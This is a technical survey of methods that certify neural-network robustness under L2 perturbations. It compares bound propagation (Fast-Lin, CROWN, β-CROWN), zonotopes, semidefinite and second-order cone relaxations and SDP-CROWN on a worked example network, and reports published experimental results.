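CROWN fails on this input while the older Fast-Lin succeeds. CROWN chooses each neuron's lower line to fit as closely as possible, but the best fit for one neuron does not always give the best bound on the margin.

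### Where the ball is lost

On the original worked network, no choice of slopes improves the bound. Let x̂ be the origin again. Plain interval arithmetic bounds each of the four ReLU outputs between 0 and ρ, which gives a margin of at least 1 − 4ρ and a certified radius of 0.25. Bound propagation uses the upper lines, because all four output weights are negative. As in the mixed-integer relaxation over the box, the slopes cancel and the offsets add up, so the margin is at least 1 − 2ρ and the certified radius is 0.5. Fast-Lin, CROWN and α-CROWN all give this answer, since they differ only in the lower lines. With w = 0, the dual-norm term is zero, so the shape of the ball no longer affects the result.

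Each hidden range is correct on its own, because x1 and x2 can each reach ρ, though not both at once within the ball. But the upper lines hold for every combination of values within the ranges, including the corner (ρ, ρ), where the margin is 1 − 2ρ. The constant 1 − √2·ρ is a valid lower bound throughout the ball, but it exceeds the margin at the corner, so bound propagation cannot produce it.

The loss is usually partial, because the method uses the box only to build the linear function and then minimises that function over the ball itself. With x̂ = (0.2, 0.1) and ρ above 0.2, the upper lines give

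|x1| ≤ ρ + (0.2/ρ)(x1 − 0.2),  |x2| ≤ ρ + (0.1/ρ)(x2 − 0.1)

The offsets again add up to 2ρ, but the slopes no longer cancel. The sloping parts can add at most √(0.2² + 0.1²), about 0.224, over the ball, compared with 0.3 over the box. The certified radius is therefore 0.388, compared with 0.35 from verifying the enclosing box and an exact radius of 0.495.

The offsets loosen the bounds more when the network has more inputs. When every coordinate of x̂ is 0.03, the 20-input network from the previous section has an exact radius of 0.089, but bound propagation certifies only 0.043.

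A solver that keeps all three sides of each triangle, along with the exact ball constraint, does no better on the worked network at the origin. When x1 = x2 = 0, the triangles allow all four ReLUs to output ρ/2, which again makes the margin 1 − 2ρ. A convex relaxation has to allow averages of feasible points, and the inputs x1 = ρ and x1 = −ρ average to 0 while their absolute values average to ρ. However, |x1| and |x2| can both average to ρ only if the averaged points are corners of the box, which lie outside the ball. For points inside the ball, the average of |x1| + |x2| is at most √2·ρ. The triangles don't enforce this limit because each one constrains a single neuron.

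### The best relaxation of one neuron

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, put most of the fast verifiers of the time into one framework and found a limit they all share. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's graph over an interval, so no convex relaxation of that single constraint can be tighter. If the inputs to a layer can take every combination of values in a box, the triangles together also form the smallest convex set for the whole layer. Chiu and colleagues see this as why bound propagation is tight under L∞. The triangles together no longer form the smallest convex set when the inputs range over an L2 ball, as the worked network shows.

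Some verifiers bound the margin through a dual problem, which replaces constraints with penalties and adjusts their sizes to maximise the bound. Salman and colleagues prove that this approach is subject to the same limit. Their framework allows any convex set of inputs, so the result also covers the L2 ball.

Even the best relaxation of each neuron can give a loose relaxation of the network. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the optimal relaxation exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under L∞. It certified only slightly larger radii than a fast dual method, and the distances found by PGD attacks were still 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. The relaxation is therefore not tight in general, even under L∞. The inputs to neurons in deeper layers do not fill a box under either distance, and the L2 ball adds a further loss at the start of the network.

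*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit with a stronger relaxation of single neurons, and its fast algorithm beats the strongest possible method based on triangles. This would not help with the worked network, because each neuron there depends on only one input, so the triangle is already its best convex relaxation, even over the ball.

### The first L2 results

The 2018 experiments are dated, but they show that keeping the ball constraint in a solver can help on trained networks. On a small MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified a mean L2 radius of 0.628. Solving one program for the output with the exact ball constraint raised this to 0.756, and the full solver, which solves one for every neuron, raised it to 0.918. The nearest adversarial examples an attack found were 1.196 away on average. Fast-Lin's certified radius was 32% smaller than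 the full solver's under L2, compared with 3% under L∞. However, Fast-Lin took about 3 milliseconds per image, while the full solver took 23 seconds.

CROWN improved on Fast-Lin's mean L2 radius by 21% on a larger MNIST network and by 26% on a CIFAR-10 network. Zhang and colleagues reused the networks, images and target classes from the Fast-Lin experiments, so CROWN's radii can be compared with the attack distances from those experiments.

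| Network | Distance | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Attack | Attack divided by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | L2 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 1.892 | 8 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | L∞ | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.130 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | L2 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.973 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | L∞ | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.022 | 13 |

By this measure, CROWN did no worse under L2 than under L∞. Perhaps the bounds loosened so much in the deeper layers of these ordinarily trained networks that the looseness from the L2 ball was hardly noticeable. CROWN's weakness under L2 is much clearer in the experiments of Chiu and colleagues, who trained their networks to have a small Lipschitz constant.

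### Splitting neurons and adding cuts

β-CROWN adds branch and bound over unstable neurons to α-CROWN. Every split adds a constraint on the sign of the neuron's input, which β-CROWN includes in the linear function with an adjustable multiplier β.

For the worked network, splitting on the sign of x1 alone does not improve the bound. In the branch x1 ≥ 0, the lower bound on the margin is 1 − x1 − ρ, whose minimum over the ball is still 1 − 2ρ. Splitting on the sign of x2 as well gives a lower bound of 1 − x1 − x2 in the first of the four branches. The slopes no longer cancel, and the dual-norm formula gives the exact minimum, 1 − √2·ρ.

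The number of branches grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the network has n inputs, x̂ is the origin and the verifier has split on k of the signs, the bound is

1 − √k·ρ − (n − k)·ρ

For n = 20, the exact radius is 0.224. Proving robustness at ρ = 0.06 takes six splits along every path, or 64 branches. At ρ = 0.1 it takes 14 splits and 16,384 branches, and at ρ = 0.2 all 20 splits and over a million branches. Chiu and colleagues similarly report that branch and bound works for small L2 radii, where fewer neurons are unstable, but can fail completely for larger ones.

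Cutting planes avoid some of this branching. A cut is an extra linear inequality that holds for every real input but rules out some of the false points that the relaxation allows. One cut is enough for the worked network:

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2) ≤ √2·ρ

This cut excludes the point where every ReLU outputs ρ/2 and makes the bound exact. A solver given only the enclosing box cannot find it, because the sum reaches 2ρ at the box's corners.

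GCP-CROWN and BICCOS extend β-CROWN with cuts from a mixed-integer solver. Chiu and colleagues added the L2 constraint to the solver's problem so that the cuts would reflect the ball. This helped only a little on their largest CIFAR-10 network, where both tools reached a verified accuracy of 6%, compared with 5% for β-CROWN and 2.5% for α-CROWN. The network in the worked example needs a cut that involves all of its neurons. If large networks also need cuts that link many neurons, a general solver may struggle to find them within a few minutes.

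### Zonotopes with round noise

A zonotope describes each value in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms that vary independently between −1 and 1. *Fast and Precise Certification for Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adds noise terms φ1, …, φn that share a single limit, such as φ1² + … + φn² ≤ 1. The L2 ball can then be written directly as x_i = x̂_i + ρφ_i, without enclosing it in a box. Affine layers add no approximation error because they change only the centre and the weights on the noise terms, and the dual-norm formula gives the range of each value.

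The loss comes at the ReLUs, as before. Zonotopes enclose an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and use a new, independent noise term for the position between them. For the worked network, this gives

ReLU(z) = z/2 + ρ/4 + (ρ/4)·ε,  with ε between −1 and 1

The four values of z cancel when the network adds its ReLUs, which removes all the round noise. The four new terms can all equal 1 at the same time, so the sum can reach 2ρ and the bound is again 1 − 2ρ. The two bounds agree because Fast-Lin's parallel lines also describe a zonotope, as Salman and colleagues point out.

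### Quadratic bounds on a ReLU

Replacing the straight upper line with a parabola does recover the ball in the worked network. For any c > 0,

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + c)²/(4c)

The right-hand side is never negative, and it exceeds z by (z − c)²/(4c), so it is always at least max(0, z). Adding up the four ReLUs gives

|x1| + |x2| ≤ (x1² + x2²)/(2c) + c ≤ ρ²/(2c) + c

With c = ρ/√2, the right-hand side is √2·ρ, and the bound on the margin is exact. Each parabola still describes only one neuron, but the squares add up to the quantity that the L2 ball limits.

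CROWN's quadratic version would not use these parabolas, because subtracting them from the margin leaves a function that curves downwards, and minimising such a function is a non-convex problem. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using straight lines as upper bounds for neurons with negative weights and quadratic lower bounds for neurons with positive weights. All four weights in the worked network are negative, so their version also returns 1 − 2ρ. With one hidden layer, the non-convex problem can still be solved efficiently, because there are efficient methods for minimising any single quadratic function over a Euclidean ball. In a deeper network, the parabolas for later layers would need a limit on the sum of squares of the hidden values, and separate ranges for each neuron give only a loose limit.

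## Semidefinite relaxations of the verification problem

A semidefinite relaxation extends the idea behind the parabolas in the previous section to the whole network. It treats every square and product of the network's values as a separate variable, which turns quadratic constraints into linear ones. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, developed the version that most later work builds on. They tested it only under L∞ but noted that it also handles L2 attacks.

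### From products to a matrix

Let s be the input of a ReLU and z its output. Then z = max(0, s) is equivalent to three conditions:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z(z − s) = 0

The equation forces z to be either 0 or s, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Only the equation is non-linear, because it contains the products z² and zs. The relaxation deals with them in four steps:

1. Put the number 1, all the inputs and all the ReLU outputs into one list, v = (1, x1, …, xn, z1, …, zm).
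2. Form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries in v. Its first row is v itself.
3. Rewrite the conditions using the entries of P. For a ReLU with input s = w·x + b, the equation says that the entry for z² equals a weighted sum of the entries for z·x1, …, z·xn, plus b times z. This is linear in the entries of P.
4. Require P to be positive semidefinite, which means that uᵀPu ≥ 0 for every vector u, but drop the requirement that P has rank one.

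Every matrix of the form vvᵀ is positive semidefinite, because uᵀvvᵀu = (u·v)². It also has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Keeping the rank condition would give back the original problem, which is hard to solve, so the relaxation drops it. The allowed matrices then form a larger, convex set, and the minimum margin over this set is a lower bound on the true minimum. Minimising a linear function over such a set is a semidefinite program (SDP).

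The L2 ball needs only one more constraint. If X_ii is the entry for x_i², expanding the squares gives

X_11 + … + X_nn − 2(x̂1x1 + … + x̂nxn) + ‖x̂‖² ≤ ρ²

This is linear in the entries of P, so the ball needs no enclosing box or polytope. A box takes more constraints, one for each coordinate. The survey by Li and colleagues nevertheless lists semidefinite methods as supporting only L∞.

### Vectors in place of numbers

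A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors. The relaxation therefore replaces every number in the network with a vector, written here in bold. The number 1 becomes a unit vector **e**. The value of an input x1 is the dot product **x1**·**e**, and the entry for its square is ‖**x1**‖². If all the vectors are parallel to **e**, the matrix has rank one and describes an actual input. If **x1** is not parallel to **e**, the entry for its square is larger than the square of its value.

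For a ReLU, the condition z(z − s) = 0 becomes **z**·(**z** − **s**) = 0, so **z** and **z** − **s** meet at a right angle. The points that satisfy this form a sphere with **s** as its diameter. Its centre is **s**/2 and its radius is ‖**s**‖/2. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, bases his analysis on this sphere, which the two linear conditions cut down to a cap. The largest output that the relaxation allows is

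**z**·**e** = (**s**·**e** + ‖**s**‖)/2

In the worked network, with x̂ at the origin, let **p** be the vector for ReLU(x1) and **q** the vector for ReLU(−x1). The first lies on a sphere with centre **x1**/2, the second on a sphere with centre −**x1**/2, and both spheres have radius ‖**x1**‖/2. When the vectors are added, the centres cancel and the radii add up, so ‖**p** + **q**‖ is at most ‖**x1**‖. The same holds for x2. The four ReLU outputs therefore sum to at most

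‖**x1**‖ + ‖**x2**‖ ≤ √2 · √(‖**x1**‖² + ‖**x2**‖²) ≤ √2·ρ

The margin is at least 1 − √2·ρ, which is the exact minimum. Bound propagation gives only 1 − 2ρ because it lets its values for |x1| and |x2| both reach ρ. In the semidefinite relaxation, the value for |x1| can reach ρ only if the vector **x1** has length ρ, and the ball constraint then forces **x2** to be zero.

The argument also works for other centres and for more inputs:

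| Network | Centre x̂ | Certified radius, bound propagation | Certified radius, SDP | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | Origin | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 inputs | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.388 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 20 inputs | Every coordinate 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

With 20 inputs and x̂ at the origin, branch and bound needed over a million branches to prove robustness at ρ = 0.2, while the semidefinite relaxation proves it without branching.

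### One neuron and several neurons

Raghunathan and colleagues observe that, for a single ReLU, the triangle used by linear methods is at least as tight as the semidefinite relaxation. For example, if the ReLU's input can range from −1 to 3, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.75 at an input of 0, while the semidefinite relaxation allows up to 0.87. The two agree if the range is symmetric around zero.

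The semidefinite relaxation has the advantage when several neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), where the task is to maximise z1 + z2. They consider a box around the origin, but the L2 ball is just as easy to work out by hand:

| Allowed inputs | True maximum | SDP | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 ball | 2ρ | 2ρ | 2.41ρ |
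| Box | 2ρ | 2.41ρ | 3ρ |

The triangle relaxation bounds each output separately. The semidefinite relaxation links them, because the squared lengths of the vectors for x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 sum to 2(‖**x1**‖² + ‖**x2**‖²). The ball limits this sum to 2ρ², so the two vectors cannot both be long. The box limits it only to 4ρ², and the semidefinite relaxation is then no longer exact.

This advantage grows with the number of inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a layer of m ReLUs with d inputs, where each weight is randomly +1 or −1 and the inputs range over a box of radius 1. The triangle bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m), which is smaller by a factor of order √d when m = d. Repeating their proof for an L2 ball of radius 1 gives a semidefinite bound of a constant times (m + √(md)),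 while the triangle bound is at least m√d/2. The semidefinite bound is again smaller by a factor of order √d when m = d.

Their experiments show that the difference also matters on trained networks. They tested an adversarially trained four-layer MNIST network at an L∞ radius of 0.1. The linear relaxation proved none of the 1,000 test images robust, while the semidefinite relaxation proved 82% of them. PGD attacks succeeded on 9%, leaving 9% undecided. Solving the semidefinite programs took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 minutes for the linear ones.

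### When the relaxation is exact

Zhang calls the relaxation tight if it has only one solution and all the vectors in that solution lie on one line, in which case the solution also gives the worst input. The worked network at the origin does not meet this definition, even though its bound is exact, because it has four equally bad inputs and the solver may return a mixture of them. This does not affect a robustness proof, which needs only the bound.

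Zhang's theorems cover a different question from the usual one: which input nearest to x̂ brings the network's output within a distance τ of a target ẑ? For a single neuron, he proves that the relaxation is tight exactly when

τ ≥ |ẑ|  or  τ < ẑ/(1 − min(0, x̂/ẑ))

With a target of 1, the relaxation is always tight if x̂ is zero or positive. If x̂ = −1, it is loose for τ from 0.5 up to 1. For τ = 0.4, the nearest suitable input is 0.6, and the relaxation gives the correct distance of 1.6. For τ = 0.8, the nearest suitable input is 0.2, at a distance of 1.2, but the relaxation gives only 1.04. Its distance is too small because the vector **x** can point away from **e** and so satisfy the ReLU conditions closer to x̂ than any real input does.

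For one layer with weight matrix W, the relaxation is tight if x̂ already produces an output within τ of the target, which makes the answer zero. It is also tight if every target value is positive, τ is small enough, and Wx̂ is not too far from the target. The exact conditions are

τ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ))  and  ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min²/(2τκ)

where ẑ_min is the smallest target value and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They do not cover the worked network, where two neurons have opposite weights and WWᵀ therefore has no inverse. The usual question about the margin corresponds to letting τ grow without limit while the target moves away, and Zhang reports that the relaxation is often loose there. The exact answers for the worked network therefore do not mean that the relaxation is exact for one-layer networks in general.

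The relaxation is usually loose for networks with several layers. Zhang's example is ReLU(ReLU(x)), which is the same function as ReLU(x) but has a looser relaxation. To see the effect on a certificate, consider a single input x and the margin 1 − |x|, which equals 1 + x − 2·ReLU(x) because |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x. With x̂ = 0, the semidefinite bound is 1 − ρ, which is exact. Replacing ReLU(x) with ReLU(ReLU(x)) leaves the margin unchanged but lowers the bound to 1 − √2·ρ, so the certified radius drops from 1 to 0.707. The bound is lower because the first output vector can already point away from **e**, and that vector is the diameter of the second sphere, which loosens the relaxation further.

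Ranges for the hidden neurons help reduce this loss. In the example, the first ReLU's output z1 lies between 0 and ρ, so z1² ≤ ρz1. Adding this constraint raises the certified radius to 0.8. The range also shows that the second ReLU is always on, and replacing it with z2 = z1 brings the radius back to 1. Raghunathan and colleagues found such constraints essential on trained networks. Without them, the relaxation failed to prove robustness for more than 90% of images.

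Zhang's experiments follow the same pattern. For his target question on a convolutional MNIST network, the relaxation was tight in up to 100% of cases with only the first layer, and in none with two or more layers.

### Proofs by adding up inequalities

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, approach the same kind of relaxation from control theory. They collect quadratic inequalities that hold for the allowed inputs and for the activations, then combine them using the S-procedure, which multiplies each inequality by a weight and adds them up. An SDP solver searches for weights that make the total imply the desired property for all real numbers. If such weights exist, the property holds for the network.

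The worked network has a proof of this kind that one can check by hand. Let p = ReLU(x1), q = ReLU(−x1) and c = ρ/√2. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

x1²/(2c) + c/2 − p − q + [p(p − x1) + q(q + x1)]/c = [(p + q − c)² + (x1 − p + q)²]/(2c)

The ReLU conditions make the term in square brackets on the left zero, and the right-hand side is never negative, so p + q ≤ x1²/(2c) + c/2. This is the same bound we got from the parabolas. Together with the matching bound for x2, it limits the sum of all four outputs to √2·ρ. The weights are 1/c for the ReLU conditions and 1/(2c) for the ball.

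Ellipsoids suit this framework as input sets because an ellipsoid ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1 contributes a single quadratic inequality with one weight. The L2 ball is the case where A = I/ρ and b = −x̂/ρ. A box needs one weight per coordinate, and a polytope needs one for each pair of linear inequalities that the method multiplies together. The set of safe outputs can also be an ellipsoid, so the method applies to standard robustness under L2, where the output vector must stay within δ of its original value. Fazlyab and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on L∞.

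Their description of the activations is also more general. ReLU, sigmoid and many other functions have slopes between 0 and 1, so any two neurons with inputs s_i, s_j and outputs z_i, z_j satisfy

(z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j − s_i + s_j) ≤ 0

The inequality holds even if the neurons are in different layers, provided they use the same activation function. Fazlyab and colleagues say that such links between layers make their bounds tighter than those of Raghunathan and colleagues, especially for deep networks. Applying the inequality to one neuron at two different inputs leads to LipSDP, a bound on the Lipschitz constant.

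*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) studies when this method, known as DeepSDP, gives exact answers. Zhang's results do not apply directly, because DeepSDP must also represent the input set and the set of safe outputs. Azuma and colleagues find conditions for exactness in three cases: a single neuron, one layer with an ellipsoid of inputs, and one layer with a box of inputs. The box case requires a diagonal weight matrix, so that each neuron depends on only one input and the problem reduces to single neurons. The ellipsoid result applies to the L2 ball, but none of the three results covers more than one layer. They also note that DeepSDP was less accurate than other verifiers in an earlier comparison.

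Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*, generalize the construction. They assign a symbol to every input and output of a network component, write the relations between the symbols as quadratic constraints, and relax the resulting quadratic program to an SDP. Changing the distance or the activation changes only the corresponding constraints. In their experiments on L2 robustness, they report an average improvement of 60% over their benchmark.

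### Solving the program without storing the matrix

For an MNIST image and a network with 200 ReLUs, the matrix P has almost a million entries. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) describes this as close to the limit of a leading commercial solver. General-purpose solvers use interior-point methods, whose running time can grow as n⁶ and memory as n⁴ for n neurons, so doubling the number of neurons can multiply the running time by 64. Even factorising a dense n × n matrix once takes time proportional to n³. At n = 10,000, the matrix has 100 million entries, and factorising it takes hundreds of billions of operations.

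Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, search for the weights of the inequalities instead of the matrix. The search can stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

The weights do not have to make the proof work exactly. If they do not, the quadratic expression left over at the end can be negative because its matrix has a negative smallest eigenvalue, −γ. The expression is still at least −γR², where R² is an upper limit on the sum of the squares of all the values in the network, so subtracting γR² from the bound makes it valid. Dathathri and colleagues use a version of this correction and adjust the weights with gradient steps.

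Finding the smallest eigenvalue requires only matrix-vector products. The solver can compute these with forward and backward passes through the network, much as in training, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons and it can run on graphics processors. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on convolutional networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. Under L∞, verified accuracy rose from 1% with linear relaxations to 88% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The method accepts any quadratic input constraint, including the L2 ball, but these results don't show how quickly it converges under L2.

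### The low-rank method and its L2 results

Chiu and Zhang replace each number in the network with a short vector of r coordinates. These vectors are the rows of a matrix U, and UUᵀ can represent any positive semidefinite matrix of rank r or less. Setting r = 1 gives the original verification problem, and setting r to the size of UUᵀ gives the full relaxation. For 784 pixels and 200 ReLUs, r = 10 reduces the number of variables from about 485,000 in the full relaxation to about 10,000.

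The shortened problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a point that is only locally optimal. This would be dangerous if the certificate relied on the value at that point, because the true minimum could be lower. Chiu and Zhang use the weights that the solver returns along with the point:

1. Solve the problem for a small r and take the weights of the constraints.
2. Compute the smallest eigenvalue of the leftover matrix. If it is almost zero or positive, return the corrected bound.
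3. Otherwise, add a column to U. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue gives a direction in which the new column lowers the margin.
4. Solve again from there.

The returned bound is valid at every stage and never exceeds the full relaxation's bound. Chiu and Zhang prove that the procedure reaches the full relaxation's answer if the solver avoids points where a ReLU's input is zero. The proof may require r on the order of √n, but in their experiments r never had to exceed 10.

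They tested the method under L2 on three MNIST networks from the study by Salman and colleagues, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. One network was trained normally, one adversarially, and one with a method designed to make linear certificates succeed. The table shows how many of 1,000 correctly classified images each method proved robust, and the average time per image. The first column of results gives the number of images that survived a PGD attack. "LP" is the best possible linear relaxation based on triangles, and "SDP with ranges" adds the neuron ranges that the LP uses.

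| Training | L2 radius | Survived PGD | SDP with ranges | SDP | α,β-CROWN | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762, 47 s | 757, 28 s | 672, 24 s | 209, 8 s |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 411, 56 s | 392, 20 s | 248, 138 s | 11, 11 s |
| For linear certificates | 1.0 | 755 | 730, 218 s | 708, 29 s | 641, 10 s | 411, 16 s |
| For linear certificates | 1.5 | 505 | 391, 98 s | 350, 23 s | 316, 64 s | 23, 20 s |
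| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911, 128 s | 866, 21 s | 797, 23 s | 728, 8 s |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381, 156 s | 187, 30 s | 124, 253 s | 37, 19 s |

The comparison between the LP and the SDP with ranges is the most informative, because both start from the same neuron ranges. On the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, the LP leaves 565 of the 774 surviving images undecided, while the SDP with ranges leaves 12. This SDP takes 4 to 16 times as long as the LP across the experiments. Adding the ranges to the SDP helps most on the ordinary network at the largest radius, where it doubles the number of proofs.

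The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less conclusive. All the tools ran on a laptop, and α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds per image. It benefits from a fast GPU, and its developers have improved it since 2022, so it might settle more of these images today. The networks are also tiny, with 200 hidden neurons in total. SDP-CROWN handles larger networks by using semidefinite bounds inside a linear verifier.

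### Second-order cones between the two

If a matrix is positive semidefinite, so is each of its smaller diagonal blocks. For the 2 × 2 block of two values a and b, this means that the square of the entry for ab is at most the product of the entries for a² and b². These are second-order cone programming (SOCP) constraints. SOCP is more general than linear programming but takes much less computation than semidefinite programming. Enforcing the constraints for only some of the 2 × 2 blocks gives a relaxation between the linear and semidefinite ones.

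*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig et al., 2026) builds a hierarchy of such relaxations. It starts with the triangles and adds variables for products of neuron pairs that have wide ranges and a strong influence on the margin. Each product must satisfy its 2 × 2 condition and four linear inequalities based on the ranges of its factors. For example, if a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 2, then (a − 1)(b − 2) ≥ 0, which is linear once ab has its own variable. Adding products takes more time but can only tighten the bound, so the user can choose how much time to spend.

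On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Maleki and colleagues report higher verified accuracy than with linear programming and results competitive with α,β-CROWN. On their fully connected MNIST network, the method was orders of magnitude faster than the SDP. They also propose a procedure that runs fast verifiers first for each rival class and the slow one only where these fail. The procedure matched the SDP's verified accuracy on that network and cut the average time by up to 86%.

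All of this is for L∞, and it is unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to L2. In the worked network, adding the ball constraint to the 2 × 2 conditions leaves the margin bound unchanged at 1 − 2ρ, because together they still allow all four ReLUs to output ρ/2 when x1 = x2 = 0, with entries of ρ²/4 for x1² and x2².

A different cone constraint would recover the exact answer. Since 2·ReLU(s) − s = |s|, every ReLU satisfies

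(2z − s)² ≤ S

where S is the entry for s². Applied to ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1), this limits their sum to the square root of the entry for x1², and the ball then limits the total to √2·ρ, as in the full relaxation. Each neuron in the worked network depends on only one input, which makes S a single entry. For a neuron that combines hundreds of pixels, s² contains the products of all the pairs, and a cone relaxation would need a cheap way to keep those products consistent with one another.

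## SDP-CROWN and its 2026 successor: semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

In 2025, Chiu and colleagues introduced SDP-CROWN, which combines the speed of bound propagation with much of the accuracy of semidefinite relaxations. They solved the semidefinite relaxation of a single layer analytically and put the resulting formula into bound propagation, so the verifier never has to solve a semidefinite program.

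### A new offset for the same slopes

Let z be the vector of inputs to one layer's ReLUs. In its backward pass, bound propagation replaces c·ReLU(z), a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs, with the linear lower bound g·z + h, which holds for every z in a box.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and computes a new offset, which only has to hold on an L2 ball with centre ẑ and radius R. The main theorem says that for every λ > 0 and every choice of slopes,

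c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h(λ) whenever ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ R

h(λ) = −½ · [λ(R² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (φ1² + … + φn²)/λ]

φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0)

Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from a semidefinite relaxation in four steps:

1. Split each z_i into a positive part u_i and a negative part v_i, so that z_i = u_i − v_i, ReLU(z_i) = u_i and u_i·v_i = 0. The ball constraint then contains only u_i, v_i and their squares.
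2. Relax the squares to separate variables. No product of two different neurons appears, so a 3 × 3 matrix per neuron replaces one large matrix for the whole layer.
3. Form the dual problem, which searches for weights on the constraints. The ball gets the weight λ and neuron i gets a weight μ_i, and the matrix conditions reduce to λμ_i ≥ φ_i².
4. The best choice is μ_i = φ_i²/λ, which leaves λ as the only weight to choose.

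Any weights that satisfy the constraints of the dual problem give a valid lower bound, so λ does not have to be optimal. One can also check this without semidefinite programming. Inside the ball, ½λ(‖z − ẑ‖² − R²) is zero or negative, so adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z cannot raise the value. The new expression splits into a separate problem for each neuron. Apart from constants, neuron i contributes

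(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i)·z_i + ½λz_i² if z_i ≥ 0

(g_i + λẑ_i)·|z_i| + ½λz_i² if z_i ≤ 0

The smallest value of either expression is −φ_i²/(2λ), and adding the constants gives h(λ). The bound holds for any λ > 0, so the verifier can search for λ with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for its slopes.

For a neuron with c = −1, g = −½ and ẑ = 0, the same calculation gives ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + ½λz² + 1/(8λ). This is the parabola that recovered the ball in the discussion of bound propagation, and λ sets its curvature. SDP-CROWN in effect puts a parabola on every neuron in the layer and uses the ball to limit the sum of the squares.

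### Balls centred at zero

If ẑ = 0, the φ_i no longer depend on λ, and h(λ) is largest at λ = ‖φ‖/R. The offset is then

−R · ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂

where the minimum applies to each neuron separately. With the same slopes, the box around the ball gives −R times the L1 length of the same vector. The L1 length of a vector with n entries is between 1 and √n times its L2 length, so the offset shrinks by at most a factor of √n. The full factor requires all the entries to have the same size. There is no gain if only one neuron has a negative weight, because the vector then has only one non-zero entry. (One later passage in the paper says "at least" √n instead of "at most".) Chiu and colleagues also prove that no larger offset is valid on the ball for the given slopes.

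SDP-CROWN uses the example −ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) over a ball of radius 1 around zero. The linear lower bound has slope −½ in each variable, and SDP-CROWN raises its offset from −1, the value from bound propagation, to −0.707. Minimising the linear function over the ball then gives −1.41, the exact minimum, instead of −1.71.

In the worked network with x̂ at the origin, the hidden inputs are x1, −x1, x2 and −x2. Their squares sum to 2(x1² + x2²), so they lie in a ball of radius √2·ρ around zero. All four output weights are −1 and all four slopes are −½. The vector (−½, −½, −½, −½) has an L2 length of 1, so the offset is −√2·ρ. The slopes cancel when x1 and −x1 are added, as before, and the margin is at least

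1 − √2·ρ

This is the exact minimum, while the box gives 1 − 2ρ. Four equal entries would allow a gain of 2, but the gain here is √2 because the radius of the hidden ball is √2 times the half-width of each neuron's range.

Working through the formula for the other centres gives the following certified radii:

| Network | Centre x̂ | Bound propagation | SDP-CROWN | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | Origin | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
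| 2 inputs | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.388 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
| 20 inputs | Every coordinate 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

SDP-CROWN falls slightly short in the second row because it takes its slopes from bound propagation.

### A ball for every layer

In a deeper network, the method needs a ball containing the hidden inputs to each layer. A weight matrix stretches distances by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and ReLUs do not stretch them, so the radius at each layer is at most ρ times the product of the spectral norms of the preceding weight matrices.

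The centre must be the vector of values the network computes at x̂. The paper's formula instead multiplies x̂ by the weight matrices without applying the ReLUs between them, which is not valid in general. For example, if a neuron's input at x̂ is −1 and the next weight is 1, the formula gives −1 for the next centre, but the correct value is 0. This is probably a misprint rather than an error in the method.

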